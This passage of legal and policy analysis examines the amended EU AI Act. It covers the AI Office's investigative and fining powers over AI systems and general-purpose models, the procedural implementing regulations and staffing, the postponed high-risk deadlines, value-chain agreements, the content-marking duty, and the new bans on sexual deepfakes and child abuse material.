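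### From an implementing act to four articles

The November 2025 proposal gave the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, but required the Commission to define those powers, the procedures and the penalties in an implementing act. The main fixed limit was that fines had to respect the conditions and ceilings in Article 99. According to a recital, the implementing act would also have specified which investigative powers the Office received from the EU's general market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020.

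The Commission would therefore have decided for itself how far it could intrude on companies. Member states normally control implementing acts through a committee, but the proposed paragraph did not mention one.

The legislators wrote the powers into the law instead. They left only practical matters to implementing acts, namely access to the case file and the details of limitation periods. Recital 33 of the EU's text explains that it was necessary to specify and frame "certain essential elements" of the Office's powers, along with the safeguards. It does not identify which institution insisted on this.

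The phrase "essential elements" suggests the legal ground, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. The Court of Justice held in a 2012 judgment on border surveillance at sea (case C-355/10) that these elements can include powers of public authority that seriously interfere with fundamental rights. Searching offices and imposing fines of up to 7% of turnover also seriously interfere with those rights, so a company could probably have challenged an implementing act that created such powers.

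Under Recital 33, where the new articles set conditions for a power, the Office may not avoid those conditions by relying on a related general power of market surveillance authorities.

### How the Office investigates a system

Suppose an American developer offers a chatbot in the EU through a subsidiary in Dublin, and the AI Office suspects the company of breaking the rules for systems.

The Office needs "reasonable grounds" to open a formal investigation and must notify the company when it opens one, but it can use its powers before then. Article 75a(2) repeats that a national authority may ask the Office to assess a case. It requires only a "reason to suspect" an infringement, while the procedure in Article 75(2a) requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons". An authority with weak evidence could try relying on Article 75a(2), but the four-month deadline for a reply is part of the Article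 75(2a) procedure.

**Information requests.** The Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. The company must answer if the Office issues a decision, but can ask the Court of Justice to review that decision. The Office can also order the company to keep documents and data, give access to the chatbot and explain how it works. For high-risk systems, the Office can examine the training data and, when necessary, the source code.

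**Inspection.** AI Office officials can inspect the company remotely or on site. On site, they may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They could enter the office in Dublin but not the developer's headquarters in the United States, where most of the engineers probably work. Remote inspection may partly make up for this.

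If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the Office, calling the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects an infringement. But the judge cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the Office's file. EU competition law limits national judges in much the same way.

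**Commitments.** During the proceedings, the company can offer to change its conduct. If the Office is satisfied, it can make these commitments binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Commitments can solve a problem quickly, but the case ends without a decision on whether the company broke the law.

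Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company has a right to be heard and to see the file, except for confidential information and the authorities' internal documents and correspondence.

**Decision and fine.** The Office then either closes the case or adopts a decision of non-compliance. In that decision it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and can impose a fine. Its wider powers include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system.

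**Periodic penalties** are daily payments that continue until the company does what the Office has ordered. Without waiting for the case to end, the Office can impose them on a company that refuses an inspection, leaves a binding information request unanswered or breaks its commitments.

The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" to review fines and periodic penalties, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

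### How the Office investigates a model

The AI Office follows a different procedure if it suspects a problem with the model behind the chatbot. A case can begin with the Office's own monitoring, a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or an alert from the scientific panel. Members of the public have a formal right to complain about systems but not about models, although they can still write to the Office.

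Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that model providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board before an evaluation.

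The most far-reaching power over models is the power to evaluate them. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Where the evaluation calls for it, this access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as response times, so that a provider cannot obstruct an evaluation with a very slow connection.

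The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. With those logs, a provider could learn the test questions and train its model to do well on them without making it any safer.

Independent experts can carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf. When the Commission assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with *any* provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may make recruitment harder, because the people with the most experience testing advanced models have often done so for the developers.

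If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with the request. During a dialogue about such measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

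The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before doing so, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. The Court of Justice has the same unlimited jurisdiction over these fines as over fines concerning systems.

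### Powers that exist on one side only

| Power | Systems (Articles 75a to 75d) | Models (Articles 88 to 94 and 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect business premises | Yes, in the EU | No |
| Evaluate the product technically | Yes, through access to the system; source code only for high-risk systems | Yes, including weights and source code |
| Act on an alert from the scientific panel | No specific procedure | Yes |
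| Make commitments binding | Yes, for any company under investigation | Only for providers of systemic-risk models, on reducing systemic risks |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Yes | Yes |
| Impose fines | Yes | Yes |
| Impose periodic penalties | Yes | No |
| Recover the costs of enforcement | Yes, where a company has not complied | No |

The lack of a power to inspect premises is most noticeable for cybersecurity. Providers of systemic-risk models must protect the physical infrastructure their models run on, and a building's security is hard to check through a technical interface. The Commission can demand access to the hosting infrastructure, but only to evaluate the model. Still, a right to enter premises in the EU would add little for developers whose data centres and staff are mostly in the United States or China, though it would matter more for a European developer such as Mistral.

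An inspection concerning a chatbot could also turn up evidence about its model. Article 75a(8) allows the Office to use information from its investigations of systems only "for the purpose of this Regulation". The same regulation contains the duties on models, so the wording seems to let the Office use such evidence against the model's provider. But the Office could not openly carry out an inspection to find that evidence, because it must state the inspection's subject matter and purpose, and the power covers only its tasks concerning systems.

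The lack of periodic penalties is probably the more serious gap. If a provider refuses to let the Commission evaluate a new model, the Commission can fine it only after issuing preliminary findings and giving it time to reply, and the provider may prefer a fine to a delayed release. For a system, the Office could impose a penalty for every day of refusal.

Under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures against model providers before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and if it finds an infringement on a first assessment of the evidence.

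This power has a weaker legal basis than the powers over systems. Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission based its regulation on two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. It could argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that interim measures only do so earlier. But a provider that had to cancel a release would have good reason to challenge that argument in court. Legislators avoided this problem for systems by putting the main powers in the law itself.

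The implementing regulation's rules on limitation periods also refer several times to "periodic penalty payments". Article 101 of the AI Act provides only for fines, so these references cannot give the Commission the power to impose such payments. They may be left over from the rules for another EU law.

### The maximum fines for a large company

The ceilings in Articles 99 and 101 combine a percentage of worldwide annual turnover with a fixed amount. For large companies the higher of the two applies, which in practice is the percentage. A company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion would face these maximum amounts:

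| Infringement | Provision | Ceiling | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banned practice involving a system | Article 99(3) | 7% or EUR 35 million | EUR 7 billion |
| Another breach of the rules for systems, or of a binding decision or commitment | Article 99(4) | 3% or EUR 15 million | EUR 3 billion |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a system | Article 99(5) | 1% or EUR 7.5 million | EUR 1 billion |
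| A breach of the model duties, or incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a model | Article 101 | 3% or EUR 15 million | EUR 3 billion |
| Continued failure to comply in a case about a system | Article 75c(5) | 5% of average daily turnover | About EUR 13.7 million per day |

These are maximum amounts, and actual fines must be proportionate. The calculation for models also assumes that the company itself provides the model. Article 99 refers to the turnover of the undertaking, which can be a whole group, while Article 101 refers to the provider's own turnover. If a small subsidiary provides the model, the Commission may have to argue that the whole group's turnover counts.

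The fine for misleading the Office about a model can be three times as large as the fine for misleading it about a system. This makes some sense, because the Office relies heavily on what developers disclose about their models and cannot search the developers' premises.

The AI Office can also apply the 3% ceiling more widely than national authorities can. Article 99(4) lists the provisions the ceiling covers, and member states set their own penalties for other infringements. Under Article 75c(4), however, the Office can apply the ceiling to a breach of any provision that binds the company. Two companies that break the same minor rule could therefore face different maximum fines because only one of them built its own model.

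Article 75c(5) caps each day's periodic penalty at 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous financial year. On a very literal reading, the Office could charge 5% of *annual* turnover every day. For this company, that would be EUR 5 billion a day, or its entire annual turnover in 20 days.

The legislators can hardly have intended this, especially as the same sentence requires the payments to be proportionate. It makes much more sense to apply "average daily" to turnover as well as income. The company's average daily turnover is about EUR 274 million, and 5% of that is about EUR 13.7 million.

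On this reading, the penalties would take 219 days to reach the company's maximum fine of EUR 3 billion. The number of days is the same for any company whose maximum fine is set by the 3% ceiling. Periodic penalties therefore serve more to make delay expensive than to punish more heavily.

### The two procedural regulations

The Commission consulted on a draft of the regulation for models from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 on 20 July. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August. That was eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

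PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the draft sets out how the Commission acts when it suspects a violation and creates no new substantive obligations. That is largely true of the final version too, although the power to order interim measures goes beyond ordinary procedure.

Much of the regulation concerns evidence. A provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. In principle, only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the complete file. This protects competitors and customers who have given the Commission information, but the provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may be unable to check all of the evidence.

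The Commission has five years to fine a provider, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. The five years restart if the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot normally exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The Commission published a similar draft for systems on 12 October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft has nine articles on access to the file, confidential information and limitation periods. As in the regulation for models, only outside advisers would have access to the full file. Six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period, again with a limit of ten years.

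The consultation on this draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of 2026. A short delay would do little harm because Articles 75c and 75d already contain the five-year period and the right to see the file, and no infringement of the AI Act will be five years old before 2030. Under the November 2025 proposal, by contrast, the Office would have needed an implementing act to define its powers.

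Neither procedure requires the Commission to announce that it has opened a case, and the only decisions it must publish for systems are those on commitments, non-compliance and penalties. A formal investigation could therefore run for some time before the public learns of it.

### Staff for the new tasks

The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, and planned to fill them by redeploying 15 existing staff and adding 38. Only five of the 53 would be officials. Another 43 would be contract agents, whose appointments are often temporary, and five would be experts seconded from national administrations.

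The financial statement attached to the proposal estimated the cost at about EUR 11.9 million for 2026 and 2027 together. Most of this would come from money already set aside for the Digital Europe programme, which funds AI and other technologies. The estimate was made before the legislators changed the Office's remit, so it is only a rough guide to what the Office needs now.

The new Article 64(3) requires the EU to allocate "adequate resources" to the AI Office for enforcing the Act. This gives the Office an argument in budget negotiations but little more, because the article contains no figure and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The Council and Parliament still set the budget each year. Recital 29 calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which fits poorly with a plan to fill nine out of ten posts with contract agents and seconded experts.

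The Office can also recover its full enforcement costs, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules for systems. These payments will not cover routine supervision of companies that comply. Fines go to the EU's general budget, so the Office does not gain directly from imposing them.

Supervising chatbots and other systems may take staff away from supervising models. According to the Commission's financial statement, the Office's staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act in November 2025, and there were only enough of them for the tasks the Office had at the time. Moving 15 of them to supervise systems would therefore leave gaps elsewhere. About five of the 15 were to have legal and procedural expertise, which the Office would also need for its first cases against model providers.

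The Commission answers that the two tasks support each other, because the Office can use its experience of evaluating models when it examines the systems built on them. This is a good answer for a general chatbot but less convincing for much of the other work.

The financial statement lists complaints, serious incidents and tests of systems in real-world conditions among the new tasks. Many of these cases will have little to do with the dangerous capabilities that model evaluators study.

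Deadlines could make the problem worse. The Office has four months to answer a national authority's request about a system and must promptly pass on reports of serious incidents. It faces few comparable deadlines when assessing a developer's risk management or deciding whether to evaluate a model. If it is short of staff, it will be tempted to put off the work on models, even where the potential harm is greater.

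The Office has some time to recruit, because most duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The EU's next long-term budget begins in January 2028, and the number of posts it funds will indicate how seriously the member states and Parliament take Article 64(3).

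## The postponed deadlines for high-risk systems

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to the regulated products in Annex I. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Commission's November 2025 proposal set these as the latest possible dates, and the requirements would have started sooner if companies got the help they needed to comply.

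### The Commission's conditional start

Under its proposal, the European Commission would have adopted a decision once "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The requirements would have started six months after that decision for Annex III uses and 12 months after it for Annex I products. Without a decision, they would have started on the two final dates.

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, the provider of a hiring tool would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the final date, and a maker of medical devices from 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the hiring tool's deadline, because the final date would have come first.

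The proposal did not define "adequate". Its recital 22 listed harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, but did not specify whether all three had to be ready. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the deadlines when only its guidelines were ready. Some business groups wanted a stricter condition. According to Niestadt, the small-business association SMEunited wanted both standards and official guidance to come first, and the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a year after the standards were in place.

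The draft would also have given Annex I products two conflicting start dates, because it added the mechanism to Article 113 as a new point without deleting the old point (c), which set the date at 2 August 2027. The final law replaces point (c).

### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

The Council and Parliament both dropped the mechanism and kept the two final dates. Parliament's committees cited predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council's presidency also cited legal certainty in a press release republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The EU's data protection authorities had questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty, as Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports.

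CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had also proposed these dates. This is weak evidence of its influence because the dates were already in the Commission's text.

Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and six months' notice would have been short for a company that had to redesign a product. But the legislators also ruled out an earlier start. If the Commission had adopted its decision on the day the law entered into force, the Annex III requirements would have started on 27 January 2027, about ten months earlier than they will. Because the standards were so late, the requirements would more likely have started a few months earlier at most.

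A fixed date does not help companies if the standards are late again. Recital 40 of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union calls on the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time", but the regulation sets no consequence if it fails. However, by 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on how the high-risk requirements fit with product law, and by 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on monitoring systems after their sale. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to use the monitoring guidance.

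### Missing standards and late authorities

Recital 40 attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the support for companies and the national authorities. It concludes that keeping the original date would have risked significantly increasing costs.

Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, the Act requires the training data of a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative" but does not explain how to test this. A harmonised standard could give the provider of a hiring tool a test method, and the tool would be presumed to conform if the provider followed it. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025. In March 2026, Parliament's committees still thought that key standards might not be ready by August.

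Standards are voluntary, so companies can comply without them. But they then have to work out for themselves what the law requires, and an authority may later disagree. Large companies can bear that risk more easily than small ones.

The Commission was responsible for some of the missing support. Its proposal listed about a dozen sets of guidelines still in preparation, including some on which systems are high-risk and how to apply the requirements. The final law does not postpone Article 6(5), which obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying systems, so the Commission got no extra time to do so.

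Niestadt cites the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between EUR 68 million and EUR 204 million. These figures differ by EUR 136 million, as do the low and high estimates for the whole proposal, so the delay seems to account for all of the uncertainty in the total. Even the high estimate for the delay is below the EUR 222.75 million in savings that the Commission expected from turning companies' AI literacy duty into a task for public authorities.

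### Whether the same grounds applied to models

The reasons for postponing the high-risk deadlines applied poorly to general-purpose models. Delays in setting up national authorities did not affect the providers of these models, because the Commission supervises them itself. There were also too few certification bodies, but the obligations for these models do not require certification.

The lack of standards is a closer parallel, because general-purpose AI models had no standards either. But providers of those models had the code of practice, and the Act provides no such code for the high-risk requirements.

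If the Commission's mechanism had applied to general-purpose models, and the positive assessment of the code on 1 August 2025 had counted as confirmation that support was available, a six-month wait would have ended on 1 February 2026 and a 12-month wait on 1 August 2026. Both dates fall before 2 August 2026, when fines became possible, so the year without fines had in effect already given model providers a transition period.

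Companies that asked for a pause in the summer of 2025 could reasonably complain that they had little time to prepare, because the final code appeared only 23 days before the model duties began. By November this argument was much weaker, and a delay would mainly have helped the providers that had done the least to comply.

### The two timetables

The postponement widened the gap between the rules for a model and the rules for the systems built on it.

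| Date | Provider of a general-purpose model | Hiring or credit-scoring system built on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | No duties yet | The Act's first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for new models | No change |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can impose fines | Transparency duties start; original date for the high-risk requirements |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties extend to older models | No change |
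| 2 December 2027 | No change | High-risk requirements start |

The high-risk requirements for Annex III uses were originally due to start 12 months after the duties for general-purpose AI models. That gap is now 28 months. For Annex I products, it grew from 24 months to 36.

Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on another company's model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the model's provider for giving the start-up inadequate documentation. But the start-up does not have to meet the high-risk requirements on data quality, human oversight or accuracy until 2 December 2027. An employer that uses the tool also has until then to meet the duties for users of high-risk systems.

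It makes sense for the model duties to come first, because the start-up needs the model provider's documentation to prepare its own. But the original 12-month gap would have been enough for that, and nothing in the recitals suggests that the legislators wanted a longer one for this reason.

### What authorities can enforce before December 2027

The Act's bans and transparency duties already apply to systems. The transparency rules kept their date of 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The AI Office can enforce both sets of rules against companies that build systems on their own models, and national authorities are responsible for most other systems.

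The bans cover a few hiring and credit practices. Employers are banned from using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that rates applicants' enthusiasm from a video interview may already be illegal. A lender could break the ban on social scoring if its system penalised people for behaviour unrelated to credit. Most hiring and credit systems do neither of these things.

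The transparency duties in Article 50 also leave out much of what matters to applicants. A chatbot that interviews people must make clear that it is a machine, but this duty does not apply to a tool that ranks CVs in the background, because the tool does not interact with applicants. Article 26, which the legislators postponed, contains a separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

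Some duties outside the postponed parts of the Act will probably take effect later too. For example, Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The September 2027 deadline for the guidance on monitoring supports this reading, since it would make little sense if providers had needed a monitoring plan since August 2026.

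The authorities still have work to do in the meantime. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the AI Board discussed enforcement priorities, recent incidents and the new transparency duties on 17 September 2026. Companies also have reason to prepare early. Mills warns that a business that rebrands somebody else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, can take on the provider's obligations. For example, an employer that puts its own name on a hiring tool may have much more to do by December 2027 than it expects.

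### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems that are on the market before the requirements start have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026, and the proposal moved it to as late as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes. The final law ties the cut-off to the requirements' new start date.

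For companies with Annex I products, the requirements start 12 months later than planned, but the cut-off moves by 24 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028. The new wording is slightly imprecise because it refers to a single "date of application of Chapter III", while Article 113 contains several. The sensible reading is that each type of system has its own cut-off.

According to Recital 39, a company that lawfully sells even one copy of a system before the cut-off can go on selling copies of the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold on 1 December 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while an identical tool first sold two days later would have to comply at once.

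The exemption for old systems has two limits. The bans still apply to them, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A public employment service therefore has a deadline for its existing tool, but a private recruitment agency does not.

Whether a tool built on a general-purpose model keeps the exemption depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Under the original Act's recitals, the term means the same as "substantial modification", which includes a change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the underlying model with a much newer one could well meet this test, since it can change how the tool ranks people. Model developers regularly retire old versions, so a company that relies on a hosted model may be unable to keep its design unchanged for long. The exemption is probably worth more to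 companies that run their own copy of an open model.

The exemption for existing systems also gives companies a reason to release a system before the cut-off and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make it fairer. The data protection authorities objected to the exemption as early as 2021, Reed Smith notes. In 2026 they added that a delay would leave more high-risk systems permanently outside the requirements, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*.

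A general-purpose AI model released before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not its provider changes it. Among older high-risk systems, the legislators kept a similar deadline only for those intended for public authorities.

### The dispute over the delay

Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised the postponement. The data protection authorities acknowledged the practical problems but warned that a delay could affect fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly, according to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*.

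People still have some protection in the meantime. EU law already bans discrimination in recruitment, and the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

But these laws mostly help after something has gone wrong, and only if the person affected suspects it. An applicant who receives a standard rejection may never learn that software ranked the applications. The high-risk requirements are meant to make providers look for such problems before they sell a system, and no other EU law requires this as broadly.

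Defenders of the delay can answer that requirements without standards or working authorities would not have protected people very well either. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the longer timetable reasonable. The lack of standards and working authorities is a good reason to postpone the technical requirements, but not all the requirements. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to assess them. The data protection authorities asked the legislators to consider keeping the original dates for obligations that directly protect people's rights, such as transparency. It is hard to see why the legislators didn't do this for the duty to inform applicants, which would have put little burden on companies.

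Other critics thought the law did too little for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the law only gives the EU more time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) describes companies as similarly frustrated with the EU's simplification drive as a whole.

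Raposo is right that a later date does not make a requirement any lighter. But the Commission's stated problem was that companies lacked the means to comply in time, and more time is a reasonable remedy for that. The delay will have served its purpose if the standards are ready by the middle of 2027. If they are not, companies will be in much the same position as in 2026 and will probably ask for another postponement, with this one as a precedent.

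The duties in Chapter V already cover the model behind a hiring tool, but they make the delay only a little less serious. Recital 37 lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address, including bias, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. Many of these depend on how a company uses a model. Two firms can build hiring tools on the same model, and one tool may treat older applicants unfairly because of its instructions or the past hiring decisions it uses as examples. The model's provider could meet every Chapter V duty without learning of this.

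The extra duties on systemic-risk models don't fill the gap either, because a biased tool used by a few hundred employers would rarely count as a systemic risk. The documentation that model providers must supply is more useful, because a start-up can learn about a model's known limits from it. But the high-risk requirements don't oblige the start-up to act on that information until December 2027.

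## Other amendments that reach model providers

The amending regulation also changed several rules outside Chapter V that companies making general-purpose models have to follow. Two apply even if the company supplies only a model. One requires a written agreement with companies that build the model into high-risk systems, and the other sets conditions for using sensitive personal data to correct bias. The rules on marking AI-generated content and the new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material apply only to systems, so a model developer has to follow them if it also offers a chatbot or an image generator.

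| Provision | Company that supplies only a model | Company that provides a system | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement, Article 25(4) | Bound | Bound, if its system becomes part of a high-risk one | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Help for a new provider, Article 25(2) | Not bound | Bound, if someone turns its system into a high-risk one | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
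| Marking of generated content, Article 50(2) | Not bound | Bound | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| New bans, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Not bound | Bound | 2 December 2026 |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias, Article 4a | Permitted, under conditions | Permitted, under conditions | 27 July 2026 |

### Written agreements with makers of high-risk systems

The 2024 version of Article 25(4) already required a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text adds an "AI model" to the list of supplies and leaves the rest of that sentence unchanged.

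The two added words probably clarify the duty more than they extend it. The Act already described models as components of AI systems. The paragraph's original exemption for free and open-source components also did not apply to general-purpose models, and this exception would have been pointless if the paragraph did not cover them.

The fine is a bigger change. A new point (da) adds breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to Article 99(4), which lists the breaches subject to the 3% ceiling. The 2024 list did not mention Article 25. A developer that gives a customer poor documentation could therefore face a national fine in addition to one from the Commission. A mid-sized developer gets the lower cap even if its model poses systemic risk, because the negotiators dropped the exclusion Parliament had wanted.

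The Commission proposed no change to Article 25. The negotiators' working document of 8 May 2026, which sets the institutions' texts side by side, shows that Parliament introduced the fine and wanted to name model providers in paragraph 2. The Council's position contained neither change. The words "AI model" in paragraph 4 appear only in the column for the final agreement, so the negotiators seem to have moved Parliament's idea from paragraph 2 to paragraph 4.

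This weakened the duty, because Parliament's version listed what model providers must hand over, whereas paragraph 4 leaves the details to a contract. A start-up that builds a hiring tool has little bargaining power against a large developer and may have to accept the developer's standard terms. The start-up can at least point out that the agreement must enable it to "fully comply" with the Act. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary contract terms, under a part of the paragraph that the legislators did not change.

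Besides the documentation that Article 53 requires, the agreement could cover access for testing and notice before the developer replaces the model version that the tool uses.

Open models are harder to fit into this scheme. A start-up can download an open model's weights without contacting its developer, yet Article 25(4) requires the two to have a written agreement and has no equivalent of the open-source exemption in Article 53. The Act does not settle whether the licence and published documentation can count as that agreement. Accepting them would be sensible, provided that they contain what the start-up needs. In November 2025 the European Commission was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which would be a good place to settle the question.

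The fine may also not apply to some model suppliers. Parliament wanted it to cover "third parties, including providers of general purpose AI models", but the final text refers to "providers and operators". The fine applies to developers of general-purpose models, because the Act defines them as providers. A firm that supplies only a narrow model, such as one that reads X-rays, may be neither a provider nor an operator. According to the working document, the Commission was to supply wording for a recital on this point, but none of the adopted recitals explains the changes to Article 25.

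The legislators postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for a model in a hiring tool and on 2 August 2028 for a model in a medical device. The amending regulation moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach, and Article 25 is not on the list of requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 17 to 25 where product law protects people at least as well. A developer could therefore have different duties for the same model depending on the product that contains it.

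### When a customer turns a chatbot into a high-risk system

Under Article 25(2), a recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The 2024 text already required the chatbot's original provider to give the agency information, technical access and other assistance.

The amending regulation adds Parliament's list of documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but only where these are relevant. It also changes "reasonable" access to "targeted" access. The negotiators removed Parliament's reference to model providers, so this paragraph binds a model developer only if that developer offered the original system.

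The final text keeps the opt-out for providers that clearly rule out such a change. Many providers will probably do so, since it takes only a sentence in the terms of use.

Paragraph 4 contains no such opt-out. If a developer sells access to a model under terms that forbid high-risk uses, the paragraph as written still applies when a customer ignores those terms. But an authority would have good reason not to fine the developer for failing to help a customer break their contract.

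### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. A provider can do this with a watermark (a pattern hidden in the content) or with metadata attached to the file. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing.

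Under the 2024 Act, all such systems would have had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market by then until 2 February 2027, so that providers could adapt "without disrupting the market". The Council accepted this date. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, and the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026.

An image generator released in May 2026 therefore had four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking its images, while one released on 3 August 2026 had to mark them from the first day. The legislators gave content generators no open-ended exemption like the one for older high-risk systems.

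The duty also covers "general-purpose AI systems", which are systems such as ChatGPT that are built on general-purpose models and can serve many purposes. A developer that only supplies an image model to an app company does not have to mark anything, because the app company provides the system.

The model's developer is often better placed to add a watermark. Recital 133 of the 2024 Act says that providers can build marking techniques into a model to help the companies that use it. The app company must still make sure the mark survives its own processing, such as image compression. The duty also applies to open-source systems, because the Act's general exemption for them does not cover Article 50 or the bans in Article 5.

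### The bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The 2024 Act did not specifically ban generating sexual images of real people. It required professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes, which does little to help the person depicted. The Commission's 2025 proposal did not change the list of banned practices.

Spain proposed a new ban in the Council. In comments that the Council collected, Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus. Parliament's position was to ban systems that generate or alter images and videos to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. The Council's position also covered audio and child sexual abuse material, as does the final law.

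The first new ban, in point (ba), covers only realistic material. Recital 12 excludes cartoons, for example, as well as edits that do not make existing intimate material more explicit. The second ban, in point (bb), covers child sexual abuse material as an existing EU directive defines it.

A provider can break either ban in two ways. One is to offer a system that is intended to produce the banned material, such as an app that advertises undressing people in photos. The other concerns systems with ordinary purposes. Offering such a system is illegal if both of these conditions are met:

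- The banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

Suppose users discover that a slightly reworded request usually makes a popular image generator undress people in uploaded photos. The outcome is reproducible and was probably foreseeable, so the case depends on the safeguards.

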